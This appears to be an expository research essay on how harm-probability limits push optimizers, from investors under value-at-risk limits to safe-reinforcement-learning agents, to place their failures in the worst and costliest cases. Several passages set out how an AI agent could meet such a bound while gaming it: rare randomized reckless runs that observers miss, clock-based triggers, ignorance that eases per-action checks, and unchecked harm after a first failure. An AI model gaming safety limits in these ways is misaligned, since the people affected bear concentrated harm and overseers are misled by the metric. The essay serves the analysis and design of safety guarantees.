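One reason to expect this is that high stakes can raise both the cost of a precaution and the harm from going without it. During a regional emergency, electricity is scarce, so holding a megawatt in reserve is expensive, and more people depend on each megawatt that still gets through. Another reason is that precautions tend to cost most where the danger is greatest. A wet floor needs a sign, but a leaking dam may require the evacuation of a valley, so skipping the precaution saves far more at the dam. In finance,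 Basak and Shapiro prove that an investor under a value-at-risk limit leaves the worst states of the economy uninsured, because insurance against those states is the most expensive at market prices.

But selection can also protect people, although only by luck. Suppose we swap the losses on busy afternoons and in regional emergencies, so that the loss from a blackout is 10,000 on a busy afternoon and 2 in an emergency (perhaps because people have already left the region). The controller's choice stays the same, since its gains haven't changed. Its expected loss is now 2.51, compared with 67.1 if the blackouts were spread out.

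Experiments with a simulated delivery robot come closer to this benign case. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, required the robot to reach a target with as little movement as possible, while avoiding obstacles and succeeding at least 60% of the time. They ran the standard optimal policy 1,000 times in each of four environments. Successful runs used 9 to 16 units of movement on average, and failed runs used less than one. In the failed runs, the robot mostly stayed near its starting point, because it used the least movement when it didn't attempt the delivery.

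These results are good evidence for the cutoff rule, since the robot failed on purpose to save effort, but they are not evidence that selection makes failures worse, because a robot that stays at home doesn't crash into anything. To prevent deliberate failures, the researchers minimize the cost of successful runs only. The robot then tries to deliver, takes shortcuts near obstacles and fails when a shortcut goes wrong. The cost of successful runs fell in all four environments, by as much as a quarter. The change makes sense for an airline, since saving fuel doesn't matter on a flight that crashes, but it may cause a delivery robot to collide with obstacles in cases where it would otherwise have left a parcel undelivered.

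If the objective simply counted the cost of failed runs as zero, the robot could improve its score by turning its highest-cost successful runs into failures. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the optimizer disregard high-cost successful runs too, provided that the runs it still counts include enough successes to meet the target.

Some of the worst harms are also easy to avoid. A chemical plant may be able to prevent an explosion by leaving one valve closed, with almost no loss of production, while it spends heavily to prevent small leaks. The plant's controller would use its allowance on the leaks. To find out whether selection is dangerous, a safety team therefore has to estimate the losses in the few scenarios with the largest gains, rather than rely on a general correlation between gains and losses.

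### Randomized policies

An optimizer doesn't need to tell scenarios apart to use its allowance aggressively, because it can create a difference between them by tossing a coin. Suppose an AI agent can follow a safe course that earns 10 and never causes harm, or a reckless one that earns 1,000 and causes harm half the time. If δ is 1% and the agent has to commit to one course, it must choose the safe one and earn 10. But if it takes the reckless course on a random 2% of runs, the probability of harm is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, and the average reward is

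0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 29.8

Nearly all runs then have no chance of harm, and the rest have a 50% chance. Someone who watches 100 runs has a 13% chance of seeing none of the risky ones.

El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, point out that a policy with no random element is optimal in problems of this kind when there are no constraints, but that constraints can make random choices necessary. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that can gamble as often as it likes. Each gamble earns 1 and has a 50% chance of ending in failure. Suppose the total probability of failure can be at most 60%. Gambling once carries a 50% probability of failure and planning to gamble twice carries 75%, so an agent that can't randomize gambles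 once and earns 1. An agent that can randomize gambles once and, if it survives, gambles again with probability 40%. This raises the total probability of failure to exactly 60% and the expected payoff to 1.19, after a 5% discount on the later reward.

The 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues shows that mixing two policies is always enough when the bound is the only constraint. Each policy without random choices can be plotted as a point, with its expected cost on one axis and its probability of safety on the other. A random mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so mixtures fill in the gaps. The lowest expected cost for a given level of safety lies on the edge of the resulting shape, and every point on the edge is either a single policy or a mixture of two. The controller can pick one of the two at random at the start and keep to it for the whole run. If the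 edge is curved rather than straight at the relevant point, one policy is enough.

A small example in Schmid and colleagues' 2026 paper makes the result look odd. A system must succeed at least 25% of the time. Trying carries a penalty of 1 and succeeds with probability 50%. Not trying carries no penalty and always fails. The only optimal policy is to try half the time, which yields exactly 25%. Always trying would double the probability of success, but it would also double the expected penalty, and the objective gives no credit for exceeding 25%.

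Forbidding random choices wouldn't necessarily prevent this. An agent could take the reckless course whenever the last two digits of the clock were 00 or 01, which would also cover 2% of runs. Its policy would be deterministic, and its failing set would be the runs that began at those times.

The 2023 paper also says that such policies make sense for a task that resets and repeats, where a failure in one run doesn't affect the next. This is because the objective and the constraint are both averages over infinitely many runs from the same starting point. This reasoning doesn't cover a system that runs once or whose failures are permanent. The 1% is the risk under the agent's policy before the coin toss, and after an unlucky toss the people affected face a risk of 50%.

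### After the harm has occurred

A run that has already failed can't fail again, so from then on the bound gives the optimizer no reason to limit the damage.

Schmid and colleagues' 2023 paper shows this with a simulated fishery. The manager wants to catch as many fish as possible over 100 periods, but must have at least a 75% chance of keeping the population at or above 13 units throughout. Below 13 units, the population almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. The optimal policy fishes more cautiously as the stock shrinks, but when the danger of a collapse is high, it "tries to fish whatever remains", because leaving those fish alive no longer helps meet the constraint and catching them still adds to the total catch.

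The researchers compared this with an older method that applies a penalty for every period below the limit, not just once. The repeated penalty protects the fish for a while, but near the end the older policy crashes the population because few periods remain to be penalized. Its total catch is 121.69 units, against 130.13 for the optimal policy.

In another experiment, a simulated vehicle had to stay out of a restricted area with 90% probability. When it entered by accident, it left as fast as it could under the repeated penalty but carried on through under the one-time penalty, because leaving would have worsened its result on the objective. Under both policies the vehicle stayed out of the area in 90% of runs, and the policy that carried on through did better on the objective on average.

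Businesses that have never heard of chance constraints behave the same way. Milner and Olsen (2008), in *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, began with a real call center that served both contract customers and others, but gave the contract customers priority only in off-peak hours, when priority mattered least. Call center contracts commonly require a certain percentage of calls to be answered within a time limit. Using a heavy-traffic approximation, Milner and Olsen showed mathematically that the center's behavior was rational under such a contract.

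Washington University in St. Louis's *Some phone agreements have a catch* (2005) reports Olsen's explanation that if the contract covers 80% of calls, the center has no obligation to treat the other 20% well. It will probably neglect them at peak times, when it needs its capacity most, and can delay them for extremely long periods without penalty. Serving other customers well may bring in new revenue. Contract customers can end up with worse service than if they had never signed.

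The call center illustrates both selection and indifference. It misses its target at peak times because meeting the target would cost most then, as the cutoff rule predicts. Callers also most need priority at those times, so the center's savings and the harm to callers rise together. Once a caller has waited past the limit, answering sooner doesn't improve the center's percentage, so the target gives the center no reason to keep the rest of the wait short.

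Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning assumes this problem can't arise. In the models of Brázdil and colleagues and of Geibel and Wysotzki, a failure ends the episode, so the agent can't act or earn reward afterwards. That assumption fits a robot that has fallen off a cliff, but not an AI agent that has leaked one confidential file and still has access to the rest.

### Why information helps an optimizer choose

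The cutoff rule assumes that the optimizer can tell scenarios apart. If the power-grid controller couldn't distinguish a regional emergency from a busy afternoon, its blackouts would be spread across both in proportion to their probability. Better forecasts would let it concentrate them in the emergencies. Engineers generally want controllers to respond to new information. *Joint dynamic probabilistic constraints with projected linear decision rules* (2016) treats fixing every decision in advance as a deficiency of simple chance constraints, and replaces the fixed plan with a policy that reacts to what has happened so far. Such a policy makes the controller more efficient, but it also lets the controller select more accurately which scenarios fail.

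The effect of information depends on how the limit is applied. In a simpler version of the earlier example, the hospital needs 50 oxygen cylinders on 95% of days and 200 on the other 5%. It still wants to hold as little stock as its 5% limit on shortages allows, so without a forecast it stocks 50 every day. Suppose it then gets either a perfect forecast or one that warns of two in five of the 200-cylinder days and never gives a false alarm. The limit could apply to each day separately, so that the probability of a shortage given that morning's forecast must be at most 5%, or it could apply only to the average over all days.

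| Forecast | Bound on each day: average stock | Bound on each day: average shortage | Bound on the average: average stock | Bound on the average: average shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 7.5 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Warns of two in five bad days | 53 | 4.5 | 49 | 8.5 |
| Perfect | 57.5 | 0 | 47.5 | 10 |

If the bound applies to the average, better forecasts reduce the stock and make the shortages worse. With a perfect forecast, the hospital stocks 50 cylinders on ordinary days and none on bad days. The 50 cylinders it used to stock on bad days were too few to prevent a shortage, so removing them leaves the proportion of days with a shortage at 5%.

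If the bound applies to each day, the hospital can't give up on a day that it knows will be bad. Better forecasts then help patients, but the hospital has to hold more stock, so by its own measure the partial forecast is worth −3 and the perfect one −7.5.

Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gave an example with the same pattern. Under a chance constraint, information about an uncertain quantity had a negative value, and perfect information had the lowest value of all. Blau called this an apparent dilemma, because in ordinary decision theory a decision-maker can ignore free information and so can't be made worse off by it. A bound on each day removes that option, since stocking 50 cylinders after a certain warning would break the rule. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that use a set of probability distributions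 instead of one. Free information can harm such an agent if it has to act on what it learns, but not if it can choose a policy that ignores the information.

Blau's example started an argument that lasted more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, complained that Blau had drawn broad philosophical conclusions without developing them. Hogan, Morris and Thompson then made the general case against the method in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*. Their analysis rests on the difference between mathematical and economic equivalence. They conclude that a modeler who moves from a model that assigns a cost to shortfalls to one with a chance constraint loses much of what made the first model useful in practice.

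Suppose that each missing cylinder costs the hospital ten times as much as stocking one. Without a forecast, an extra cylinder beyond 50 would be needed on only 5% of days, so it would cost 1 and save 0.5 on average. The hospital therefore stocks 50, as it does under the chance constraint. With a perfect forecast, a hospital that pays for shortages stocks 200 cylinders on bad days, while one that only has to keep its average probability of a shortage within 5% stocks none.

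In *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied that their critics had analyzed a simple artificial example incorrectly and then used it to condemn the whole method. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* that this point was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

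In 1985, Jagannathan rewrote the chance-constrained problem as one of maximizing a utility function, which eliminated the negative values of information. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that the new problem wasn't equivalent to the old one and so couldn't refute Blau. Jagannathan, in *Response*, gave a counterexample to a claim LaValle had relied on. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information in terms of chance constraints.

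Judging by the hospital figures, much of the puzzle seems to come from not specifying when the bound applies. AI safety guarantees also differ in when they apply. CORA, the safeguard for mobile-app agents, limits harmful actions only on average, so harm could still be certain in a few recognizable situations. The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues checks each action against what is known at the time, so it works like the bound on each day.

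One drawback of checking each action is that it can reward ignorance, as Blau's negative numbers show. A hospital manager who had to meet the daily bound, and whose bonus depended on low stock, would do better to cancel the forecast, because the hospital could then comply by stocking 50 cylinders every day. Similarly, an optimizer whose actions must pass a check based on its own current information may score higher if it never finds out which actions are dangerous.

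## Investors under a limit on the probability of loss

Economists have worked out exactly which cases fail for one kind of optimizer, an investor with a value-at-risk limit. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, proved that such an investor takes losses in the worst states of the economy, and that the largest losses are greater than they would be without the limit.

### The investor's problem

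An investor starts with wealth W₀ and trades stocks and a riskless bond until a fixed date to maximize the expected utility of final wealth, E[u(W)]. Utility rises with wealth, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so the investor dislikes risk. A risk manager requires that the probability of final wealth falling below a floor F be at most α.

maximize E[u(W)], subject to E[ξW] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

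The last condition is a harm-probability bound with α as the allowance, and it caps value-at-risk at W₀ − F.

The budget depends on the state price ξ, which is the cost today of one unit of wealth in a given state, divided by that state's probability. Suppose a boom and a crash each have a probability of 1%, with ξ = 0.5 in the boom and ξ = 3 in the crash. A contract that pays $100 only in the boom costs $100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = $0.50, and one that pays $100 only in the crash costs $3. The crash contract costs more because people are poorer in a crash and value the money more. When Basak and Shapiro extend their model to a whole economy, state prices are highest in the states where output and the stock market are lowest.

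They assume a complete market, in which an investor can achieve any pattern of final wealth across states that the budget allows. Choosing a portfolio then amounts to buying wealth separately for each state.

### Three regions

Without the limit, the investor buys wealth in each state until one more unit is no longer worth its price. This happens when u′(W) = yξ, where y is the value to the investor of a slightly larger budget. Let I(yξ) be the level of wealth that satisfies this equation. With the limit, the best final wealth is

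W = I(yξ) if ξ < ξ₁

W = F if ξ₁ ≤ ξ < ξ₂

W = I(yξ) if ξ ≥ ξ₂

In good states, where wealth is cheap, the investor follows the ordinary rule and ends above the floor. In intermediate states the ordinary rule would leave wealth below the floor, so the investor buys just enough insurance to reach it. In the worst states the investor buys no such insurance and follows the ordinary rule again. The state price exceeds the upper cutoff ξ₂ with probability exactly α, so the investor uses all of the permitted probability of loss.

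The failing set follows from the cutoff rule. The gain from failing in a state is the utility of following the ordinary rule there rather than holding the floor, after counting the cost of each:

g(ξ) = [u(I(yξ)) − yξ · I(yξ)] − [u(F) − yξ · F]

As ξ rises, this gain grows at the rate y(F − I(yξ)), which is positive wherever the ordinary rule would leave wealth below the floor. The investor therefore gains most from failing in the states where insurance is most expensive, whatever the exact form of the utility function. Preferences and starting wealth affect how much the investor loses, but they don't change the ranking of states. A timid investor and a bold one who face the same market and the same α fail in the same states, provided that the limit binds on both. If a regulator imposed the same limit on every bank, this would be a reason to expect them to fail together.

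One of the paper's examples has a one-year horizon, starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, α = 0.01 and an interest rate of 5%. The market price of risk, which is the extra return per unit of volatility, is 0.4, so a stock with 25% volatility would earn 10 percentage points a year more than the bond. The investor has logarithmic utility, so doubling wealth always adds the same amount of utility. Without a limit, this investor would hold stocks worth 1.6 times their wealth and borrow the difference.

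With these values the cutoffs are ξ₁ = 0.99 and ξ₂ = 2.23. Good states have a probability of about 62%, intermediate states 37% and the worst states 1%. The formulas give the following final wealth in five sample states:

| State price ξ | Wealth without a limit | Wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 2.3 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

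Between state prices of 2.2 and 2.3, the limited investor's wealth drops from 0.90 to about 0.40. No outcome falls between those two levels.

The investor ends up poorer in the worst states because insuring the intermediate states costs money and the budget is fixed. The money has to come from the uninsured states, both good and bad. With logarithmic utility, the limited investor has about 11% less wealth in each of these states than an investor without a limit. The limit doesn't prevent this cut in the worst states, since wealth there is below the floor anyway.

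### How much worse the worst losses are

Basak and Shapiro's Proposition 2 compares the average size of large losses with and without the limit. It assumes that the interest rate and the market price of risk are constant, and that the investor has constant relative risk aversion, which means that attitudes to a given percentage loss don't depend on wealth. Let w be the limited investor's wealth just past the upper cutoff (0.40 in the example). The proposition states that

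E[(w − W) · 1{W ≤ w}]

is at least as large with the limit as without it, where 1{W ≤ w} equals 1 if wealth is at or below w and 0 otherwise. The same is true if each loss is weighted by its state price, which gives its value today.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the point from which losses are measured. Measured from w, as in the proposition, the average loss in the example is more than twice as large with the limit. The chance of losing over 60% of starting wealth also more than doubles, from 0.45% to 0.98%. But measured from the floor of 0.9, losses in the worst 1% of states, weighted by state prices, are only about 8% larger with the limit. Basak and Shapiro report in a note to their table of results that this last increase ranges from 1% to 10% across all their combinations of risk aversion, horizon and α.

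In this example, the limit also cuts the investor's chance of ending below the floor from 28% to 1% and reduces the average shortfall over all outcomes by nearly 90%. A regulator who cared about the average shortfall would be right to impose it. But the limit backfires if the regulator's main concern is the rare loss large enough to bankrupt a firm and its creditors, and Basak and Shapiro point out that regulators encourage these limits to prevent such losses.

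A higher floor reduces wealth in the worst states. It is about 11% lower than without a limit when the floor is 0.9, and about 22% lower when the floor is 1, which requires the investor to avoid any loss in 99% of cases. Lowering α also reduces wealth in the states that still fail, although there are fewer of them.

The limit changes the investor's behavior well before the final date. When the economy has deteriorated and could end up on either side of the upper cutoff, a small change in the market determines whether final wealth should be 0.9 or less than half of that. The investor prepares for both outcomes by buying more stock. Halfway through the year in the example, the share of wealth in stocks can reach about 1.75 times what it would be without a limit. If the economy is already much worse, the investor stops trying to keep wealth above the floor and returns to the share they would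 hold without a limit.

Such buying can affect the whole market. Basak and Shapiro model an economy with two investors, one under the limit and one not, both with logarithmic utility. They find that the limit makes the stock market more volatile when it is falling and less volatile when it is rising. They suggest this might help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, when value-at-risk limits were widely used, but they don't test the explanation against data.

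### Limiting the expected loss instead

Basak and Shapiro's remedy is to limit the average shortfall below the floor, again weighted by state prices:

E[ξ(F − W) · 1{W ≤ F}] ≤ ε

This quantity rises with the probability of a shortfall and its average size. The solution still has three regions, and the first two have the same form as before. But in the worst states, the investor now holds more wealth than an investor with no limit.

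This is because every extra dollar in a failing state now helps meet the limit, even if it doesn't bring wealth up to the floor. The limit works like a discount on wealth in those states. With ε = 0.01 and the other values unchanged, the discount is about 46%, and the investor holds about 65% more wealth in each of the worst states than without a limit. Wealth no longer drops suddenly at the upper cutoff, and the investor never puts a larger share into stocks than an investor without a limit would.

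| | No limit | Probability limit (α = 0.01) | Expected-loss limit (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ending below the floor | 28% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Average wealth when below the floor | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Average shortfall over all outcomes | 0.051 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Average wealth in the worst 1% of states | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Under the expected-loss limit, the investor falls below the floor three times as often as under the probability limit, but the failures are much milder and the average shortfall is slightly smaller. An inspector who only counted failures would still prefer the probability limit.

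For many realistic cases, Basak and Shapiro report that losses in the worst states are two to ten times as large under a probability limit as under an expected-loss limit. The highest ratios come from comparing a loose probability limit (α = 5%) with a strict expected-loss limit (0.5% of starting wealth), so much of the difference reflects how strict each limit is. The example above allows a better test. There, shortfalls under the probability limit are worth about 1.4% of starting wealth. An expected-loss limit of 2% allows more shortfall overall, but losses in the worst 1% of states are still 62% larger under the probability limit.

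The remedy makes losses less severe but doesn't change which states they occur in first. The investor still takes them in the states with the highest prices, because insurance costs most there.

### Limits that the risk manager re-evaluates

Basak and Shapiro's main model applies the limit once, to wealth at the final date. Banks usually check value-at-risk far more often. In *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) study a trader whose risk manager re-evaluates the limit continually. Contrary to Basak and Shapiro, they find that this trader always takes less risk than a trader without a limit, and that extreme losses become less likely.

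*The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) explains how such a limit works. At each moment, the risk manager uses the trader's current holdings to estimate the distribution of losses over a short window, such as the next ten days. Because the manager doesn't know how the trader will trade during the window, the manager assumes no change. In the version that Cuoco and colleagues use, this means assuming that the proportion of wealth in each asset stays fixed.

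Under this assumption, a limit on value-at-risk becomes a limit on the size of the position. A stock with 25% annual volatility has a standard deviation of about 5% over ten trading days. If returns follow a normal distribution, the 1% value-at-risk is 2.33 standard deviations, or about 11.6% of the position (ignoring the stock's expected return). A trader whose value-at-risk is limited to 10% of wealth can therefore put at most 86% of wealth into the stock. The investor in Basak and Shapiro's example wants to hold 160% of wealth in the stock in ordinary times and up to 280% when the floor is in danger. The re-evaluated limit prevents the investor from taking that larger position.

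The choice of risk measure then matters much less. Under a normal distribution, the 1% expected shortfall is 2.67 standard deviations, so an expected-shortfall limit of about 11.5% of wealth would allow the same 86%. Cuoco and colleagues prove that in their setting every limit of one kind has an equivalent of the other. Shi and Werker (2012), in *Short-horizon regulation for long-term investors*, also find that the two kinds of limit lead to similar portfolios when regulators impose them repeatedly. But for a pension plan that starts with 96% of the assets it needs, applying either limit annually can cost the equivalent of 2.5% to 3.8% of initial wealth over 15 years.

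Applying the limit repeatedly may not stop an investor from arranging to fail in the worst states. Basak and Shapiro say they also analyzed a repeated limit and found that the optimal policy kept the same structure, but they leave out the details. Their result is compatible with Cuoco and colleagues' if Basak and Shapiro's investor can trade freely between checks, and so can still arrange to fail only in the worst states of each period. Cuoco and colleagues' model restricts what the trader holds at every moment.

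It also relies on ordinary assets, whose losses grow in proportion to the position. Suppose a trader could buy a contract that pays a small premium but has a 0.5% chance of a ruinous loss within the window. The 1% value-at-risk would show no loss, however many contracts the trader bought. Armstrong and colleagues argue that access to derivatives can make even a re-evaluated expected-shortfall limit ineffective, but the traders they model care little about extreme losses, unlike Basak and Shapiro's investor.

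### Jumps and risks that nobody can hedge

Prices in Basak and Shapiro's model move continuously, without jumps. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou's conference draft *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (2013) adds jumps in the stock price and lets the investor hedge them with options. The three regions remain, but very high state prices become more common when investors demand extra compensation for jump risk. To keep the probability of failure at 1%, the investor has to raise the upper cutoff, in one case from 2.23 to 5.98. An investor who ignored jumps and kept the old cutoff would leave too many states uninsured and break the limit. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou suggest that this mistake may have contributed to financial firms' failures in the 2008 crisis.

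Zhang and colleagues also conclude that jump risk eases the problem that Basak and Shapiro found, because it moves the investor toward full insurance. Before the final date, the limited investor's wealth does exceed the unlimited investor's over a wider range of bad states. But their figures for the final date suggest that jump risk makes the problem worse. In the case with a cutoff of 5.98, y is 1.34, so the investor has about 25% less wealth in each uninsured state than without a limit. In the case without a jump premium, the gap is 11%.

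Complete markets are a strong assumption too, since real investors can't buy insurance for every state. Escobar-Anel, Havrylenko and Zagst (2022), in *Constrained portfolios in incomplete markets*, drop it by letting volatility change in ways the investor can't fully hedge. In their solution, the investor's final wealth under the limit depends only on how the best portfolio without the limit would have done, and never falls when that portfolio does better. The failing states are therefore the ones where the portfolio without the limit does worst. This is close to Basak and Shapiro's result, but the ranking of states now comes from the investor's own portfolio rather than directly from market prices, so preferences may affect it.

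### Securities that default in the worst states

Credit ratings create a similar incentive outside the models. A rating measures how likely a bond is to default, and sometimes how much investors would recover, but not the state of the economy in which the default would happen. In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) prove that if investors look only at the rating, the cheapest security to supply with a given default probability p pays nothing in the worst economic states, up to a total probability of p, and pays in full in every other state. This security fails in the same states as the portfolio of Basak and Shapiro's investor, who faces a value-at-risk limit instead of a rating, although that portfolio's payoff isn't all-or-nothing.

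Banks can produce something close to this security by pooling many bonds or loans and selling ranked claims on the pool, called tranches. The most senior tranche loses money only after the junior ones have lost everything. In a large pool the bad luck of individual firms averages out, so total losses depend almost entirely on the state of the economy.

Suppose a severe recession has a probability of 5%. Each bond in a pool of 1,000 defaults with probability 30% in the recession and 2% otherwise. A tranche that defaults if more than 20% of the bonds do will almost certainly default in the recession and almost never at other times, so its default probability is about 5%. A single company's bond might also have a default probability of 5% if it defaults with probability 24% in the recession and 4% otherwise. An agency that looked only at default probability would rate the two alike, even though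 in a recession the tranche would almost certainly default and the company's bond probably would not.

Coval and colleagues tested whether market prices reflected this difference. They studied tranches of the CDX, an index of contracts that insure against default by large companies with good credit ratings. From 2004 through 2007, senior tranches paid investors about as much as single-company bonds with the same rating. They estimated that an investor taking comparable risks with stock index options could have earned a yield spread (the extra yield over a safe bond) four to five times that of an AAA tranche. The senior tranches still looked overpriced when the researchers assumed that the stock market could not fall by more than 60% over five years.

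Other economists dispute the mispricing. *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* (Seo and Wachter, 2016) summarizes the objections of Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang. Coval and colleagues assumed that any default would come at the end of five years, which makes the junior tranches look safer than they are. Because their model has to match the price of the whole index, it makes the senior tranches look too risky. Allowing earlier defaults and sudden failures of individual firms brings the model closer to actual prices. Seo and Wachter's model, in which the probability of an economic disaster changes over time, matches the prices of both senior tranches and index options before and during the crisis, without assuming that investors misread ratings.

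So the evidence that investors were fooled is mixed. The two sides disagree about the price of the risk, but both accept that senior tranches concentrate their losses in the worst states. Seo and Wachter describe the most senior tranches as paying out only if corporate defaults became more widespread than in the Great Depression. That didn't happen, and very few companies in the index defaulted.

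### When the theorem carries over

Another optimizer will concentrate its failures in the worst states, as Basak and Shapiro's investor does, only if it can tell states apart and the limit applies on average, as in the hospital example, rather than to each action. The limit must also be strict enough to change what the optimizer does. An allowance of 30% has no effect on an investor who would fall below the floor 28% of the time without it, and a limit has no effect on an AI system that already causes harm less often than the limit permits.

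Precautions must also cost the most in the cases where failure does the most damage. Financial markets come close to guaranteeing this, but no market sets a price for an AI system's precautions. A safety team would have to measure their burden itself, for example by comparing how much performance the system loses by staying safe in mild cases and in severe ones.

The finding that a limit makes the worst losses larger also requires that precautions in different states draw on a shared budget. The power-grid controller paid for each precaution separately. Without a limit, it would have let the power fail on every strained day, so the limit couldn't make emergencies any worse.

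Suppose a company has 40 hours a week of human review to divide among code changes written by an AI agent. It spends them all on one large change to its payment system. Review can't make that change fully safe, but it can reduce the damage a fault would do. The company then adopts a limit on the share of changes that cause a fault. The reviewers can meet the limit by switching to 40 small changes, each of which they can make safe in an hour. The share of faulty changes falls, but the change to the payment system goes out unreviewed.

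This last result also depends on the optimizer being one that would protect the worst states to some degree even without the limit. Basak and Shapiro's investor would do so because each further loss hurts more than the one before, and the investor would pay almost any price to avoid losing everything. In their example, the investor under the limit keeps about 35% of starting wealth on average even in the worst 1% of states. An optimizer that didn't mind larger losses would have no reason to keep anything in those states.

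## Optimizers indifferent to the size of the loss

Basak and Shapiro's investor always minds losing more, but other decision-makers stop caring at some point. A trader may be fired whether they lose $10 million or $10 billion of a bank's money. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) proves that in a rich enough market, even a limit on expected shortfall doesn't reduce what such a trader can achieve.

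### Limited liability and S-shaped utility

Limited liability means that other people bear the losses beyond a certain point. Shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company, and its creditors lose the rest. Armstrong and Brigo point out that taking enormous risks can then be rational. A trader who seems reckless given the bank's profits and losses may be acting sensibly given how they are paid.

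Some people show a similar attitude to their own losses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it with an S-shaped utility function, in which each extra dollar gained or lost changes utility less than the one before.

The theorem needs only a condition on large losses. There must be constants c > 0 and η between 0 and 1 such that, for all sufficiently large losses,

u(x) > −c|x|^η

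Any utility function with a lowest possible value meets this condition, including one that reflects limited liability. The function u(x) = −√|x| for losses also meets it, and under it losing 10,000 is only ten times as bad as losing 100.

An agent whose utility falls with the square root of the loss prefers rare, huge losses to frequent, small ones. A 1% chance of losing 100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million both have an expected loss of 1, but the first lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.1 and the second by only 0.001.

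### Why an expected-shortfall limit fails

Rank the states of the economy from worst to best by a number x between 0 and 1, so that the worst 1% of states are those with x below 0.01. Let q(x) be the state price, ignoring interest, and φ(x) the agent's payoff. The agent's problem is to

maximize ∫₀¹ u(φ(x)) dx, subject to ∫₀¹ q(x)φ(x) dx ≤ C and (1/p) ∫₀^p φ(x) dx ≥ L

The first constraint is the budget, and the second is the expected-shortfall limit, which requires the payoff to average at least L over the worst fraction p of states. Armstrong and Brigo show that the agent can always place its lowest payoffs in the states with the highest prices. Rearranging a payoff this way never raises its cost and leaves its probability distribution unchanged, so its utility and expected shortfall stay the same.

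Their Theorem 4.1 says that if u meets the condition on large losses and q(x) grows without bound as x approaches 0, the best attainable utility is the same with the limit as without it. In both cases it is the highest value that u can approach. The proof uses payoffs with only two levels:

1. Let the agent receive k in every state except the worst fraction a, where it loses M. Take a smaller than p, and k larger than L.

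2. Choose M so that the expected-shortfall limit holds exactly. This requires (p − a)k − aM = pL, so M = [(p − a)k − pL] / a. As a shrinks, M grows without bound, but the product aM approaches the fixed amount p(k − L).

3. Work out the cost. Let Q(a) be the total price of one unit of payoff in every state of the losing fraction. Promising to pay M there raises M · Q(a), which equals aM times the average state price, Q(a)/a. Since aM settles at a fixed positive amount and the average price grows without bound, the promise eventually raises enough to buy k everywhere else, whatever the budget.

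4. Work out the utility, which is (1 − a)u(k) + a · u(−M). By the condition on large losses, the second term is above −c · a · M^η = −c · a^(1−η) · (aM)^η. This approaches zero as a shrinks, because η is less than 1 and aM stays finite. The agent's utility therefore approaches u(k).

5. Since k can be as large as the agent likes, its utility can come as close as it likes to the highest value of u. No payoff can do better, even without the limit.

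A value-at-risk limit at the same level is weaker still, because the agent loses money in less than the fraction p of states.

### A worked case

Let q(x) = 0.5 · x^(−1/2), so the total price of the worst fraction a of states is √a. The agent has a budget of zero, and its average payoff over the worst 1% of states must be at least zero. Its utility is √y for a gain of y and −√y for a loss of y.

Suppose it receives 100 in all but the worst one in 10,000 states, where it loses 9,900. The total price of the losing states is √0.0001 = 0.01, so the promise to pay raises 99, exactly what it costs to buy 100 in the other states (100 × 0.99). Of the worst 1% of states, one part in 100 pays −9,900 and the other 99 parts pay 100, which averages zero. Both limits hold, and the agent's expected utility is

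0.9999 × √100 − 0.0001 × √9,900 ≈ 9.99

The table shows three other payoffs that meet the same limits:

| Losing fraction | Payoff elsewhere | Payoff when losing | Cost | Average over worst 1% | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | −9,900 | 0 | 0 | 9.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | −990,000 | 0 | 0 | 99.9 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | −999,900 | −900 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | −999,000 | 0 | 900 | 31.6 |

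The second row multiplies both payoffs in the first row by 100. The cost and the average are still zero, so the agent can repeat this any number of times.

In the third row, the losing fraction shrinks to one in a million and the loss grows to nearly a million. The agent receives 900 for taking on the portfolio. In the fourth row, it uses that money to add 900 in every state, which moves the average over the worst 1% further inside the limit. A risk manager who watched only that average would think the fourth portfolio was the safest.

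When the required average is zero, a two-level payoff costs k × (1 − p × average state price in the losing states). If p is 1%, the portfolio is therefore free when that average price reaches 100, as in the first row. In the one-in-a-million case, the average price is 1,000.

### What the theorem needs

The market must be complete, so that the agent can choose its payoff in each state. There must be no upper limit on state prices or on the losses the agent can promise to bear. Someone must also accept the agent's promise to pay a million, even though the agent may not have the money.

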